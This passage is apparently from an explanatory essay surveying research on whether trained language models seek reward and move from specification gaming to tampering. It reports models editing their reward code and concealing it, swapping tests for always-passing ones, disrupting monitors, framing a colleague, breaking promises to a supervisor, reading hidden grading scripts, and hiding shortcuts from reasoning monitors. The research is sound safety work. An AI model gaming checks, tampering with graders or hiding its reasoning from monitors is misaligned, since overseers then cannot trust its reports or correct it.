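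Cohen has proposed agents for which some of the assumptions fail. One cares only about rewards it receives while it and its operator are inside a sealed room, so it gains nothing from influencing the world outside. Another judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. This second agent would probably leave the paper alone, because some plausible model of the world would predict that trying something so new would end badly.

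### Whether trained models want reward

The argument is about agents that try to maximise reward, which training may not produce. Alex Turner made this objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which shapes the model but doesn't necessarily make it value reward.

The podcast's host uses dogs to explain the objection. A trainer who hands out treats gets dogs that want treats. A breeder might instead breed the best performer from each litter, without ever giving a treat. The later dogs would perform well without knowing that anyone was selecting them.

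Cohen gives two replies. First, an agent that has to succeed in unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can interfere with that observation whether or not people call it "reward". Second, Cohen asks about agents that collect far more reward than any person could, "is that really going to happen without trying?"

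Human evolution looks like a counterexample because it selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their main goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on what has happened, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can test an agent in situations that have never occurred.

Part of this dispute is about wording. Cohen would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, others would say that it just wants to win, and Cohen accepts that the two descriptions mean the same thing. The substantive disagreement is about how often training produces a model so firmly set on the task that it never considers the reward channel. Cohen expects this to require an enormous built-in bias, while Turner expects it by default.

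Turner has since withdrawn the 2022 argument that a model early in training couldn't know about reward, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to reinforce. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, and partly because models may imitate the stereotype of a clever AI that wants reward, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

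To test the prediction, researchers would have to show a model that, after ordinary training, prefers getting more reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward. The model would have to show this preference more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner regards the behaviour observed so far as basically pure specification gaming.

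Turner's division depends on motive, so it doesn't match the boundary between gaming and tampering. An agent that searches for the answer its reward model scores highest seeks reward but doesn't alter the instrument. An agent can also tamper without thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as skipped because it has learned the habit. An edited test is therefore not evidence that the model seeks reward.

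### From flattery to the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first to show that a model could move from mild gaming to editing its own reward. The researchers trained models in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the earliest, a model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then placed the model in a setting it had not been trained in, where it had access to a version of its own code and could edit the function that calculates its reward.

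The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 1 in 730, and hid the tampering in 7 of them. A comparison model that Anthropic trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Turner, who gives the count as 8 rather than 45, takes the result as support for the 2022 essay, because the model nearly always left a clearly broken reward function alone. Both interpretations are reasonable, since the training made reward tampering possible where it had been absent, but the tampering remained very rare.

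Anthropic then trained the models not to flatter users. This substantially reduced tampering with the reward but didn't eliminate it. Adding more general training for helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference.

Under the classification used for the sorting function, the models had started tampering before they reached the reward code. An overseer uses the checklist to see how much work is done, so altering it falsifies a reading. The models moved from gaming to tampering when, having learned to flatter, they went on to alter the checklist. Anthropic also observed this before any training on the checklist. Altering the reward code later was a more serious kind of tampering.

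The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers designed its environments to reward dishonesty, told the models they were in training, and gave them a private scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how its products of the time, such as Claude 3, would behave in realistic conditions.

### Cheating in real training environments

In November 2025, Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They taught models about particular cheats, either through the prompt or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained the models on programming tasks in environments from Anthropic's real training process. The models learned to cheat on these tasks and afterwards also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that reward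 hacking can lead to deception and sabotage of research.

The study can't show a move from gaming to tampering, because the models had learned about both in advance. Golechha, Black and Bloom list the three cheats in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One is an object that counts as equal to anything, and another ends the program with a success code before the tests can fail it. These two exploit instrument error. The third changes the test report so that every outcome reads "passed", which is tampering. The study does show that learning to cheat at programming can affect a model's behaviour well beyond programming.

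Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models because nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the original ones. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was weaker and less consistent. Here are the results for the models that learned about the cheats only from documents and went on to use them:

| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
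| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Disrupting a monitor is the closest of these behaviours to tampering with a measuring system. But most of the rise in the overall score came from framing a colleague, so the models didn't develop a particular tendency to disrupt monitors.

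Cheating doesn't fully explain these scores. For Olmo 32B and OpenAI's largest open model, GPT-OSS 120B, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before the models had practised cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. The smaller Olmo also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment score fell, however, in a set of runs that combined the documents with hints in the prompt.

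In 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a study of a model they had deliberately trained to seek reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reward hacking could spread to autonomous cyberattacks and to helping with harmful activities that the model should refuse. It also cites the study's finding that a model can get round an AI judge through its actions as an agent. Getting round the judge is tampering only if those actions interfere with the judging itself. The study shows what a model trained to seek reward may do, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

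### When the grader and the developer want different things

Joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, bears more directly on ordinary training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two models apart.

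They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers a certain style of code and users who prefer the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is then

gap = (share of programs in that style when the grader prefers it) − (share when the users prefer it).

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader prefers. If Højmark and colleagues had stated the preferences in a prompt, the model might have treated the statements as false or detected that it was being tested. Changing only the grader's preference would also have given ambiguous results, because a model that tries to please users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes.

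To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right authority each time.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

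| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap on neutral questions of coding style also tended to grow during training, though not equally on every test. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in particular, rather than to everyone's.

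Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and in one style of code that version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, but Redwood had already judged that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

None of these results shows a move from gaming to tampering, because the tests measured whose preferences a model follows, not whether it alters a grader. In other tests, versions of o3 looked for the grading script and read it in up to a third of runs. This breaches the script's secrecy but doesn't alter the measurement. The results count against the view that ordinary training leaves models indifferent to reward, but they don't meet Turner's test, which requires an attempt to influence the signal.

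A model may not need to learn gaming first. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during this kind of training, while its rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low. This increase did not depend on the model's reasoning getting longer. A developer who watches only for gaming could therefore miss it. OpenAI also ran some of the tests from the November 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour.

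### Telling the model that the cheat is allowed

If a model generalises from one cheat to worse behaviour, a developer can try to change what it learns from the cheat. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, then removes that instruction before release. The reward still reinforces cheating, but the developer hopes the model learns to cheat when somebody permits it rather than to disregard what people want.

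Inoculation prompting leaves the false score in place, so the developer can't tell from the score whether the model is learning to do the task. Similarly, when a teacher makes an exam open-book, pupils who open their books aren't cheating, but the exam still doesn't show what they remember.

Højmark and colleagues judge that the method partly reduces the spread of misbehaviour but can still have undesirable effects. When Ward and colleagues tried several such prompts on a programming task, the best one reduced cheating after training but didn't eliminate it. That prompt did better when only half of the problems could be cheated on, and in that case it matched their own method.

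### Keeping the cheat in parameters that can be removed

That method is called GRAFT. Ward and colleagues add two small sets of new neurons to a finished model and train only those. One set, the "retain" adapter, is meant to learn the task. The other, the "forget" adapter, is meant to learn the cheats. A monitor looks at each attempt and flags the cheats it recognises. The training updates then come from different attempts:

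retain adapter: unflagged attempts + attempts at a separate, cheat-free task

forget adapter: unflagged attempts + 2 × flagged attempts.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The separate task prepares the model for this, because the model works on it with only the retain adapter switched on. The monitor decides only which neurons change and doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing from hiding a cheat.

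Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a given result, then return its solution and the function that tests it. It received the reward if its solution passed the test it returned. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that each number was used once, or by changing the numbers to make the problem easier.

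Replacing the test or removing a check is tampering, while changing the numbers is closer to exploiting instrument error. After earlier fine-tuning, the model already cheated in 4.7 per cent of attempts, and this cheating included all three kinds, so this experiment can't show a move from gaming to tampering either.

The monitor recognised only replaced tests. These were the results after training:

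| Method | Attempts with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| No intervention | Most |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Both adapters learn from everything, then one is deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Nearly none |

Penalising a model for what a monitor flags can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as happened here. With GRAFT, the model replaced tests in up to 38 per cent of attempts until the forget adapter was removed. After that, its solve rate on a cheat-proof version of the problems was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

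GRAFT even prevented the cheats that the monitor couldn't recognise. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model which already earns its reward by replacing tests has little to gain from discovering another cheat. This can't explain every result, because in some of their smaller experiments the model kept using unrecognised cheats until the forget adapter was deleted.

They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on recorded work by other AI agents. Half of the records contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labelled. When the researchers told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on roughly 30 per cent. They point out that a model that ignores such an instruction isn't following its user's wishes. Without the instruction, most methods led to little cheating and the comparison was unclear. They trained only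 one model for each method.

The method has drawbacks. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and a model that cheats on every attempt never practises the honest solution. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, and Ward and colleagues didn't measure how often penalties fail in real training. The scorer still needs to be locked against tampering, because the model has both adapters during training and cheats freely.

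The forget adapter sometimes caused other kinds of cheating in other environments. This is a smaller observation, but it may be the most useful one for judging whether gaming leads to tampering. If gaming and tampering use the same learned features, deleting what a model learned from gaming might also remove some tampering. Nobody has yet tested this by training a model only on gaming and giving it a chance to tamper before and after the deletion.

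### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or another model can search that reasoning for a plan to cheat. The late version of o3 often explicitly stated its choice between the promise and the grader. Reasoning can also reveal an interest in the scorer before the model has altered anything. None of the four checks can do this, because they need a reading to compare.

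Written reasoning is incomplete, though. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) observes that it often leaves reward hacking implicit. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts therefore contain such an action without mentioning the grader. Golechha and colleagues found that some models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt, and that this was more common when training penalised drift from the original model.

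Some of what a model leaves out may still be visible in its internal state. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been affecting what it did.

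When a model mentions reward, the meaning isn't always clear. Turner points out that "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be loose language for doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in stories. It may also express a wish for reward, for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat can make its reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

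OpenAI is similarly wary of training against reasoning about oversight. It uses the reasoning that models still write down to check whether other detection methods work. In one test, which gives the model a reason to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of runs in the late version of o3 to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In March 2026 OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.
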